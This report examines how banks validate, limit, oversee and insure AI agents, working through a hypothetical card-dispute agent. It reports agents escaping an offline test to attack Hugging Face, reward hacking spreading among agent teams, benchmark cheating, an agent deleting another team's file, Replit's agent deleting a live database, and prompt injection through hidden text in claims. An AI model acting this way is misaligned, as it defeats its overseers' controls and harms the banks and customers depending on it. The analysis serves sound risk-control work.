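An agent's tools make it riskier to test. A bank can run a credit-scoring model on old applications without affecting anyone, but a dispute agent will try to send refunds during the test. Testers need a copy of the payment system from which no money can leave, and they have to check that it is sealed off. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an extreme failure of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment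 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An agent may also behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the share reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had succeeded. When an AI reviewer had rejected the example they saw, 34% of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

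Several copies of the dispute agent might share a log of closed cases. If one copy starts granting small claims without opening the merchant's records, and the log lists those cases as successfully closed, the others may start doing the same. A bank that tested only one copy, with an empty log, would not have seen this problem.

### After launch

The test results apply only to the system that the bank tested, on disputes like the ones in the test. When the developer updates the model, the new version may well be better, but the 300 clean tests were run on the old one, so the bank cannot assume that the error rate is below 1% until it tests the new version.

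Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so a bank can test the next version before switching. The bank can reuse the 3,000 disputes its staff already decided, run the new version on them, and have people review only the mistakes. This takes much less work than starting again. But the stored disputes will gradually become less like current ones. If engineers also use them to adjust the agent's instructions, the agent may improve on those 3,000 cases without improving on others.

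An agent can make more errors without changing at all if the mix of claims changes. Suppose an agent handles 20,000 disputes a month and makes mistakes only on late deliveries, where it gets one claim in ten wrong. In March, late deliveries make up 5% of disputes, so the agent makes 100 wrong decisions. A test of 300 disputes that month would include about 15 late deliveries and have a one-in-five chance of missing the problem. In December, late deliveries rise to 40% of disputes, and the agent makes 800 wrong decisions.

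Ongoing monitoring, the last part of validation in the April guidance, is meant to catch such changes. A bank that rechecks 50 random disputes a day, about four hours' work, should find around two errors in four days if the error rate is 1% and ten if it is 5%. An alarm set at six errors would catch a jump to 5% within four days about 94% of the time, and would go off in fewer than 2% of four-day periods if the rate stayed at 1%. The sample would be far too small for rarer errors. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, staff would go from finding one error every twenty days to finding one every four, and could need weeks to be sure that the rate had risen.

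Banks can add measures that don't require anyone to judge the cases, such as the share of claims granted or the number of records the agent opens per claim. If the agent suddenly opened merchants' records half as often, the bank would have a reason to investigate before any customer complained. *Recursive Governance* proposes using graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to detect drift and trace how risk spreads in systems of agents.

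A bank can itself make its old tests out of date by extending a model beyond its original use, and the agencies advise extra analysis when it does. Putting a credit score to a new use generally takes a project and a budget, but someone in card services could extend the dispute agent to debit cards by adding a sentence to its instructions. Debit-card disputes fall under a different federal regulation from credit-card disputes, so the agent could apply the wrong deadlines to every debit-card dispute.

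### Who challenges the results?

Effective challenge carries over to agents more easily than the statistics do, because it depends on people. The bank still needs reviewers who know the subject, did not build the agent, and have enough standing to get it changed. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. They also accept outside validation of vendors' products. A bank with nobody who knows how to attack a language model could hire specialists, but it would still need someone inside who could act on their findings and delay the launch.

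Validators may want to use agents in their own work. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) reports that developers are already building agents for model-risk tasks. Such agents can read the documents that a model's builders submit, run tools and draft findings. They could save a lot of time, but if the validators' agent runs on the same language model as the dispute agent, both may overlook the same mistakes.

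The paper, which is about validating ordinary models, proposes that banks keep a complete validation process that uses no language model. A bank would authorise agents task by task and could fall back on that process if an agent failed. It could also compare the two to see whether the agent adds anything beyond ordinary automation. According to the paper, an earlier project that built agents for both modelling and model review never made that comparison for the reviewing agents.

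Validators of the dispute agent could run a similar comparison. They might plant 20 known errors in each of two comparable batches of decisions, then have one group of staff review the first batch with an AI assistant and another group review the second with ordinary software. If both groups found 12 errors, the bank would have little reason to think the assistant made the review more rigorous.

### What public test results can add

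Until recently, most public data on the safety of AI models came from their developers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched an independent source, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal. Cheating could mean tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

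A bank choosing a model for its dispute agent can reasonably use a gap that wide to rule out the worst performers. Smaller differences are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just outside that interval and is also uncertain, so the bank could not be very confident about which of the two cheats less.

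The ranking of models also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in tests of indirect prompt injection. That result may matter more to a bank whose agent reads text written by claimants.

Gray Swan's figures also differ widely between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Within Google's Gemini 4 family, Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Neon and 18.6% for Hydrogen. If a vendor told the bank only that its agent "runs on Gemini 4", the bank would not know which rate applied.

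None of these rates is an estimate of the bank's own errors. Multiplying 0.8% by 20,000 disputes gives 160 cheats a month, but that number would mean very little because Gray Swan did not test the models with the bank's instructions, tools and claims. Cheating rates also leave out honest mistakes, such as misreading a receipt. Vaid found that the rate can depend heavily on what an agent has seen its teammates do. NIST warns that its own counts of cheating are not an absolute claim about any model, since its detection tool may have missed some cases.

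Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A model is then less likely to score well because it was trained on the answers. According to Faisal, the company funds the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private evaluations.

The public scenarios may be most useful to a bank as ideas for its own tests. An agent might delete another team's file to free up space. Similarly, a dispute agent in card services that is told to clear the backlog by Friday could refund every claim of $500 or less. A validator can recreate that backlog in the test system, give the agent the deadline, and count how many merchants' records it opens before it pays.

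## What limits do firms put on what their agents can do?

Even a well-tested agent will make some mistakes, so firms also limit what it can do once it is running. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, matches its controls to what an agent can do, according to its paper *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (March 2026). A confined agent that can only read gets lighter controls. The strictest controls apply to agents that read material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data and can act on other systems, a combination that security people call the "lethal trifecta".

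The card-dispute agent has all three, because it reads what claimants write, sees account records and pays refunds. A bank could split the job so that no single agent has all three. One agent would read the claim and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the date, the amount and the type of complaint. A second agent would see only the form and the bank's records, and decide whether to pay. Hidden instructions in a claim could still make the first agent fill in the form wrongly, but they would never reach the agent that pays.

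The post mostly describes what organisations need, and it includes no test results or outside review. It is better evidence of what JPMorgan's security staff consider good practice than of which controls the bank uses.

### Logins, permissions and tools

Giving each agent its own login is one of the simplest controls. BNY, a large custody bank, told the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that it had dozens of "digital employees" with company logins and human managers. By the bank's account, it assigned each copy of an agent to a particular team, which also limits how much any one copy can access.

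A separate login would help the bank respond to wrong refunds, though it would not prevent them. If the dispute agent used an employee's login, the payment system would record the agent's refunds under that employee's name, and the bank couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

Under the principle of least privilege, the bank gives the agent's login only the access that the job requires. The dispute agent needs to look up transactions, read merchants' records and pay refunds to the card that was charged. Its login should not let it change addresses or credit limits. If refunds can go only to the original card, a successful fraudster gets back the price of a purchase but can't empty someone else's account.

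A list of permitted tools narrows this further. The agent can call only the functions on the list, and someone has to approve each addition. The approval step would slow down the employee in card services who wants to extend the agent to debit cards in an afternoon, if those need a different tool.

JPMorganChase warns that permissions that are sensible individually can cause harm in combination. The dispute agent may need to read a customer's file and write to merchants, but with both permissions it could put the customer's home address in a letter to a merchant who doesn't need it. JPMorganChase proposes labeling data with its sensitivity and purpose, and enforcing those labels wherever the data goes. The labels would then prevent the letter-writing tool from including the address.

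Software companies use similar limits for coding agents, which can delete files or send code to the wrong place. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic described a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent change files only in permitted folders and connect only to approved internet addresses, and within those limits the agent can work without asking for approval. Anthropic said the sandbox cut approval requests by 84% in its own use, though that figure is weak evidence about accidents because it measures only interruptions. After a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, Replit's chief executive said the company was automatically separating the databases that developers experiment on from live ones.

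### Caps, logs and an off switch

The $500 limit on each refund still lets the dispute agent pay out as much as $333,000 a day. If it normally pays about $55,000, a daily cap of $80,000 would leave room for busy days. If a fraudster found wording that worked every time, the bank would lose at most $80,000 before the payment system held further refunds and alerted someone. Some honest customers would have to wait until the next day.

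The bank could also cap refusals, though it has less financial reason to. If the agent usually refuses 200 claims a day, the bank could hold any refusals beyond 300 until an employee has reviewed them. A faulty update that doubled the refusals would reach the limit about three quarters of the way through the first day. A rise from 200 to 250 would never reach it, so the bank would have to find those mistakes by rechecking cases.

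Logs don't prevent harmful actions by themselves, but they make it faster to investigate them. JPMorganChase calls for complete, tamper-evident records of what agents do as they run. In a common design, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. A log's reliability also depends on which system writes it. A payment system can record the payments it made directly, whereas a language model's description of its own actions can be wrong.

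Someone also has to read the logs or write software that raises an alarm. In the opinion article *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns that an agent can do something unexpected while pursuing the goal it was given. Such behavior can be hard to spot at the time, and the problems can compound as the agent keeps working.

Once someone has noticed a problem, the bank needs to stop the agent. In July, the Bank of England was exploring "kill switches" for trading systems (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). In September, its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). The dispute agent's dependable switch, like its dependable refund cap, is in the payment system, which can stop accepting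 the agent's login. Someone on the night shift also needs the authority to use the switch without first finding an executive.

A bank that stops its agent still has 20,000 disputes a month to decide. Suppose it kept two of the ten people who used to do the work. At five minutes a case, they could handle about 4,000 a month, so the backlog would grow by about 16,000 a month. Under federal rules on credit-card billing errors, a bank has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve a complaint. Stopping the agent for a few days would do little harm, but after a month the two employees would have four months' work waiting, and the bank would start missing deadlines.

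A manager who knows this may hesitate to press the switch. As a compromise, the firm could take away the agent's power to decide but let it keep collecting the records for each case, so that employees could work faster. Some banks are at least planning for bad outcomes. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who described "day after" exercises in which banks work out how they would quickly secure or restore customers' access to their accounts.

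### How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Firms require a person's approval only for cases that meet a threshold or for a sample of cases, because reviewing every case would take too long. Even at three minutes a case, which is quicker than deciding a claim from scratch, reviewing all 20,000 disputes would take 1,000 hours a month.

A threshold sends the riskier cases to an employee before the agent acts on them. If 3,000 claims a month exceeded $200, reviewing those would take 150 hours, and the other 17,000 would go through without review. A dollar threshold is also a poor way to find wrongful refusals, because wrongly refusing even a $60 claim can hurt a customer. Having an employee review all 6,000 refusals instead would take 300 hours.

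Employees usually check random samples after the agent has acted. These checks help the bank notice a jump in the error rate but lead to few corrections. Reviewing 2% of disputes takes only 20 hours a month, but it would find at most about four of the month's 200 errors and would not help the customers or merchants affected by the other 196.

Both methods assume that reviewers notice mistakes, but experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

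A human on the loop only watches the agent. A manager in this role who waits for the dispute agent's alarms may miss problems that don't trigger one. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a similar problem among students monitoring gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When it failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly to 59% of events. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97%.

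Rare errors are even harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in a simplified version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The dispute agent's error rate is also 1%, so a reviewer would spend most of the day approving correct decisions.

Suppose the bank reviews every dispute and its staff catch half of the 200 errors. The review would take 1,000 hours and correct 100 decisions, or ten hours per correction, and no refund exceeds $500. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, each correction would take 100 hours, and the staff would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors. Having staff review every decision therefore becomes less worthwhile as agents improve, except where a single mistake could be very costly, as with the agent that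 releases $5 million wires.

None of these experiments involved bank employees or card disputes. An employee who can check the courier's records may do better than a radiologist with an ambiguous image, or may do worse at the end of the week. The bank can test how well employees catch mistakes by planting known errors among the cases. Anthropic said it built its sandbox partly because developers who constantly click "approve" may stop looking closely at what they approve.

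In May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also questioned the human in the loop as a way to govern AI. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The experiments give one reason to agree. If a junior employee approves 100 decisions a day and misses a bad one, the employee may get the blame instead of the executive who set the workload. An executive who is accountable for the agent's results has more reason to check whether the reviews catch errors.

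Holding an executive accountable does not stop an agent from issuing a bad refund either. The executive would still need caps, narrow permissions and some checking. The available controls would be the same as before, but the executive would have a stronger motive to pick the ones that work.

### Agents that customers bring

A bank that runs its own agent can choose the agent's tools and set its caps. The bank cannot do either when a customer gives a password to an outside agent and asks it to pay the bills. The agent logs in as the customer, so the bank may not know that an agent is involved.

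Unnamed sources told Mills that by October 2026 major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some of these agents seemed to act independently of the customers' instructions. The sources also said that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed rogue AI agents on its platforms.

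Several banks restricted outside agents that month. Albu (2026) collected the public statements of three of them in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Wells Fargo announced its own terms, which took effect on 24 November, in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

| Bank | Treatment of outside agents | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
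| Citi | They may not log in to accounts or make transactions | The bank's statement, reported by Albu |
| Bank of America | It limits their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise | An interview with CNBC, reported by Albu |
| JPMorgan Chase | It will keep them out until its own protective tools are ready | The bank's results call, reported by Albu |
| Morgan Stanley | It has begun to block them | Unnamed sources, reported by Mills |
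| Wells Fargo | It reserves the right to restrict or block certain tools | The bank's notice to customers, Wells Fargo |

These accounts show what the banks forbid or intend, but none includes a count of the agents the banks have kept out. A ban is also hard to enforce if a bank can't reliably tell an agent from a person.

Most banks still allow read-only access or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. Usually, the customer approves the connection on the bank's website, and the bank gives the app a digital key that lets it read the account records but not move money. The customer doesn't have to share a password, and the bank can cancel the key. JPMorgan draws much the same distinction between reading records and moving money for its own agents.

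Bank of America also believes that a person should approve money leaving an account. Human approval is more practical here than for the dispute agent, because a customer who confirms three or four payments a month knows what they are for and has time to read them.

The banks also have a commercial reason for these restrictions. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, which put the average US checking account's rate at 0.1% and the alternatives at 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

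The security concerns may still be valid, but a bank has reason to keep out even a safe agent, so the restrictions are weak evidence of how dangerous outside agents are. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise such agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### Who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake?

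Wells Fargo already held customers responsible for the people they let into their accounts. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats a transaction by a customer's delegate as authorised even if the customer "did not want or intend" it, and makes the customer solely responsible for it unless the law prohibits that.

The November terms extend this idea to software. According to the bank's summary, it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes firmer wording from a new section, under which the bank deems an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank does not monitor what agents do, even when someone has manipulated what an agent reads. It can require customers to register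 their agents. A customer who cuts off an agent has to tell the bank and keep proof, and remains responsible for what the agent does until the bank knows.

Citi changed its terms the same month. It treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). The report also lists PNC and Citizens among the banks that had revised their terms. JPMorgan and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). These are news accounts, and the exact wording of the terms matters a great deal in a dispute.

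A contract alone can't determine who bears a loss. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what customers lose to unauthorised transfers, usually to $50 if they report a stolen password within two business days. The underlying statute prevents customers from signing these rights away, and Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's liability terms are subject to applicable law. The rule does not protect business accounts, so a small company whose agent pays the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contract.

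For consumers, the answer probably depends on what went wrong:

- The agent exceeds its instructions. A customer asks it to pay an $80 electricity bill and it pays $800. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person goes too far, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. If the same reasoning applies to software, the bank's terms add little. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, similarly argues that the regulation shifts liability once a customer shares a password.
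- A thief steals the password from the agent's provider and sends $800 to himself. The customer never gave the thief access, so this looks like an ordinary unauthorised transfer, and a term that made the customer pay for it would be vulnerable in court.
- A fraudster hides instructions in a web page, and the agent sends the $800 itself. The bank can argue that the customer authorised the agent. The customer can argue that the fraudster really initiated the transfer. Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation, so it does not clearly say how to treat software.

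Lawyers expect cases like these to test the limits of consumer-protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Even when the law is clear, it may be hard to prove what the customer wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a payments conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol of September 2025 is one proposed solution. Under it, the shopper digitally signs a record of the instructions. If the agent paid $800 when the limit was $80, the record would show the limit, but the parties could still dispute who should pay.

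Shifting losses to customers also gives banks less reason to spend money on detecting hijacked agents than they would have if they refunded the victims, and most customers can't inspect an agent's permissions or test it with doctored web pages. Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna* that several of the banks that tightened their terms are developing their own AI assistants. Those banks therefore also stand to gain if customers find outside agents too risky.

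In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies on AI agents and whether they were unfair.

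## What do insurers demand, and does it change what firms do?

A bank can pay an insurer to bear some of the losses its AI agent causes. The insurer then has its own money at stake and can influence the bank's controls in three ways. It can refuse to cover AI, so that the bank has to bear the losses itself or do without the agent. It can require precautions, such as a daily cap on refunds, as a condition of cover. Or it can charge careful banks lower premiums.

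Insurers have influenced safety like this before. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington policy institute CSIS, notes that fire-insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that state and local governments usually write such private bodies' model codes into law. It calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the US, but argues that insurers are regulating mostly by withdrawing cover.

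### Which policy would pay?

Firms buy separate policies for different kinds of loss, and the card-dispute agent could cause several kinds:

- It refunds someone who did receive the goods. The bank has lost its own money. Liability insurance pays for claims that other people bring against the policyholder, so it would pay nothing.
- It wrongly refuses customers, and they sue. Errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, also called professional liability, covers mistakes in a firm's services.
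- It obeys instructions that a fraudster hid in a claim. The bank might turn to its cyber or crime policy.
- It tells a merchant that an honest customer is a fraudster. Commercial general liability insurance usually covers defamation, as well as injuries and damaged property.

Until recently most of these policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). About twenty years ago, insurers similarly found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and began selling more cyber policies.

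### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most general-liability insurers start from. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each.

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
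|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (CG 40 48, 2025) defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. CG 35 08 uses the same definition. So does CG 40 47, according to *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a note by the law firm Cohen Seglias.

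The dispute agent meets the definition because its model can write text, even if the harm comes from something the agent did. But these forms would remove little of the bank's cover, since general liability insurance would not normally pay for a wrong refund or a refused claim. The bank would mainly lose cover for the defamatory letter. A retailer could lose more. If its customer-service agent told a customer that two cleaning products were safe to mix, and the fumes injured the customer, CG 40 47 would probably remove the cover.

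Some insurers have written broader AI exclusions. W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" one for errors and omissions (E&O), directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies. Jones Day's briefing *A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A credit-scoring model arguably fits that definition, so a bank with this exclusion could lose E&O cover for statistical models it has used for decades, as well as for its AI agent's wrongful refusals.

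*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion, for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". Read literally, this would let an insurer reject a claim because a customer alleged that AI had refused a refund, even if an employee had made the decision. Courts may not read it so literally. Jones Day points out that they interpret exclusions narrowly, and that policyholders can ask insurers to delete vague phrases or add exceptions for incidental use of AI.

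### Approved, but how often used?

In most of the US, insurers file new policy wording with state regulators before or soon after they start using it. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

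*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, a trade group for insurance agents, reports a much lower approval rate. The data firm Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings and rejected below 1%. This may still be consistent with the higher figure, because if the remaining filings were pending, regulators had approved about 98% of those they had decided. Reasons for rejection included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

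Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, but one of them, AIG, said it had no current plans to use its own. In July, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The filings therefore show what insurers could do at the next renewal, but are much weaker evidence of how many firms have lost cover. Verisk also confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI.

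### When nobody broke in

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But a cyber policy usually pays after a security event, such as unauthorised access to a system, so it may not cover losses caused by an agent using access the bank gave it.

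Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) describes a company that lets an autonomous system find and repair security flaws. The system exploits one, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. This is a data breach, but there was no hacker and, at first, no unauthorised access. An insurer might still pay for it. The insurer would have a stronger case for refusing if an agent had made an expensive decision within its authority. The dispute agent would do that if a vendor's update made it refuse too many claims.

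Prompt injection falls between these cases. The fraudster never logged in to the bank's systems but took control of an agent that had. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example where payment depends on contested wording. Each insurer may also argue that another insurer's policy should pay. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that a firm may find that its policies each cover only part of the risk.

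This uncertainty gives a bank a reason to keep good records even if its insurer never asks about them. Morgan Lewis advises firms to preserve logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals, because any payment will depend on the facts. A bank that can show the fraudster's hidden text and the refund that followed is more likely to persuade its cyber insurer that someone attacked it.

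### Who sells cover for agents?

A smaller group of insurers offers affirmative cover, the industry's term for insurance that expressly covers AI losses. The descriptions below come from Armilla AI, CSIS, and Leung and colleagues, and are mostly based on sellers' public statements.

| Seller | Stated limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25 million per policyholder and $5 million per model | Claims over AI errors, including an agent's wrong decisions and failures to escalate |
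| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | $50 million per policyholder | AI liability, including agents' failures |
| Testudo | Not stated | Lawsuits over a firm's use of generative AI |
| Munich Re | Not stated | A model's failure to perform as well as its seller guaranteed |
| AXA XL | Within a cyber policy | Poisoned data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for firms that develop or deploy their own models |

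Some insurers add AI cover to existing policies. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the insurer Corgi includes it in technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies and does not sell it separately.

Armilla's policy would suit the dispute agent's wrongful refusals, since those lead to claims by customers. The $5 million limit per model could matter more to a bank than the $25 million headline figure. If the policy counts every agent built on a vendor's model towards the same limit, a bank with five such agents would have $5 million of cover for all five. The wire-transfer agent could lose that much in a single transaction.

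Munich Re's aiSure product, sold since 2018, is closer to what the bank would need for wrong refunds, which cost the bank its own money. An AI vendor guarantees its customer a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. A vendor might promise that its dispute agent will make mistakes in no more than 1% of cases. If the bank measured 5%, the vendor would owe compensation and Munich Re would help pay it. All three would also have a reason to measure the error rate properly, because the payment would depend on it.

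Without such a guarantee, the bank probably can't recover much from the vendor. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms have the common liability cap of twelve months' fees. OpenAI and some of its competitors protect customers against intellectual-property claims, but that wouldn't help with card disputes.

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by having three people code how 26 products, older policy types and exclusions treated each of 55 AI threats. Where they found any position, sellers claimed to cover the threat 53% of the time, excluded it 20% of the time and left it unclear in the rest. The 53% probably overstates the available cover, because the coders counted a threat as covered if a seller's marketing named it. CSIS reproduces an analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, of eight standard lines of corporate insurance, in which about 80% of the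 combinations of risk and policy were exclusions. Specialist products help explain the difference, since they make up much of Leung and colleagues' sample and are missing from the Geneva Association's.

### What applicants have to show

Insurers' published application questions are often basic. In one application, Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and includes a question about using generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. A bank could truthfully answer zero to the revenue question while an AI agent paid out $1.7 million a month in refunds.

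An insurer would learn more by asking what the agent can do. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes that insurers ask what authority a firm has given its agent, what controls govern it, whose approval it needs, and which systems it can change. He argues that an agent's autonomy should be one of the main factors in the price of insuring it, so the bank would pay more to insure the wire-transfer agent than the dispute agent.

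Some insurers seem to be starting to look at how firms govern and test AI before they cover it. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. AIUC ties its cover to an audit and a certificate of its own. Sneider (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The AI Insurance Application Playbook*, that insurers no longer accept applicants' word and demand logs and proof of tested controls.

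That seems inconsistent with what insurers have reported. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, cited by CSIS, the organisers found that underwriters collected little data on clients' use of AI and that insurers did not always know whether a client used AI at all. Practice may have changed since then, but Sneider's guide is weak evidence that it has changed everywhere. Chubb describes governance as "central to insurability" in its own material, but that does not establish how closely its underwriters check it.

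Pricing appears to be the least developed of the three methods. Leung and colleagues found no public product that directly prices the "lethal trifecta", which they define as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication. A bank that split its dispute agent in two to avoid that combination might therefore get no discount for doing so.

Even if an insurer offered a discount for daily checks, the bank might not start doing them. Rechecking 50 disputes a day takes four hours, which would cost about $73,000 a year at $50 an hour. If the bank paid $200,000 for its policy, a 10% discount would save it only $20,000. An insurer would have far more influence if it refused to cover the bank without daily checks, provided the bank couldn't easily switch to another insurer.

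### One faulty update at a thousand banks

Suppose the dispute agent gives a wrong $500 refund in 1 of every 1,000 disputes. With 240,000 disputes a year, the bank would expect 240 wrong refunds and a loss of $120,000. In most years, the number of wrong refunds would fall between about 210 and 270.

This is an easy loss to insure. An insurer that guaranteed the agents of 1,000 such banks would expect to pay $120 million a year. If the banks' errors were independent, the total would rarely differ from that by more than $500,000, because higher losses at some banks would offset lower losses at others. The insurer could charge each bank $120,000 plus a margin for expenses and profit.

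Now suppose all the banks use the same model, and a faulty update raises the error rate to 10% for a day. Each bank decides about 667 disputes that day and makes about 67 wrong refunds, which cost it $33,000. Together the banks lose about $33 million, a hundred times as much as on a normal day.

The insurer could probably survive one such day, since it would cost a little over a quarter of a normal year's claims. If the banks took ten days to notice, they would lose about $333 million. Selling more policies wouldn't help, because with 2,000 banks the insurer would collect twice as much in premiums but also owe twice as much after the update.

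The insurer could charge extra for this risk. If it expected one ten-day failure per decade, it would need about $33,000 more a year from each bank, or $153 million in total before expenses. But the failure might come in the first year, when the insurer would owe about $450 million and be nearly $300 million short. It would need capital or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover the shortfall. It would also have to guess the frequency, because nobody has enough experience to know whether such failures happen once in ten years or once in fifty.

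Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Leung and colleagues found that none of the 26 items in their catalogue covered combined losses of this kind. An insurer could limit how many of its clients rely on any one model, but there are only a few leading developers, and the insurer would have to know which model each client uses.

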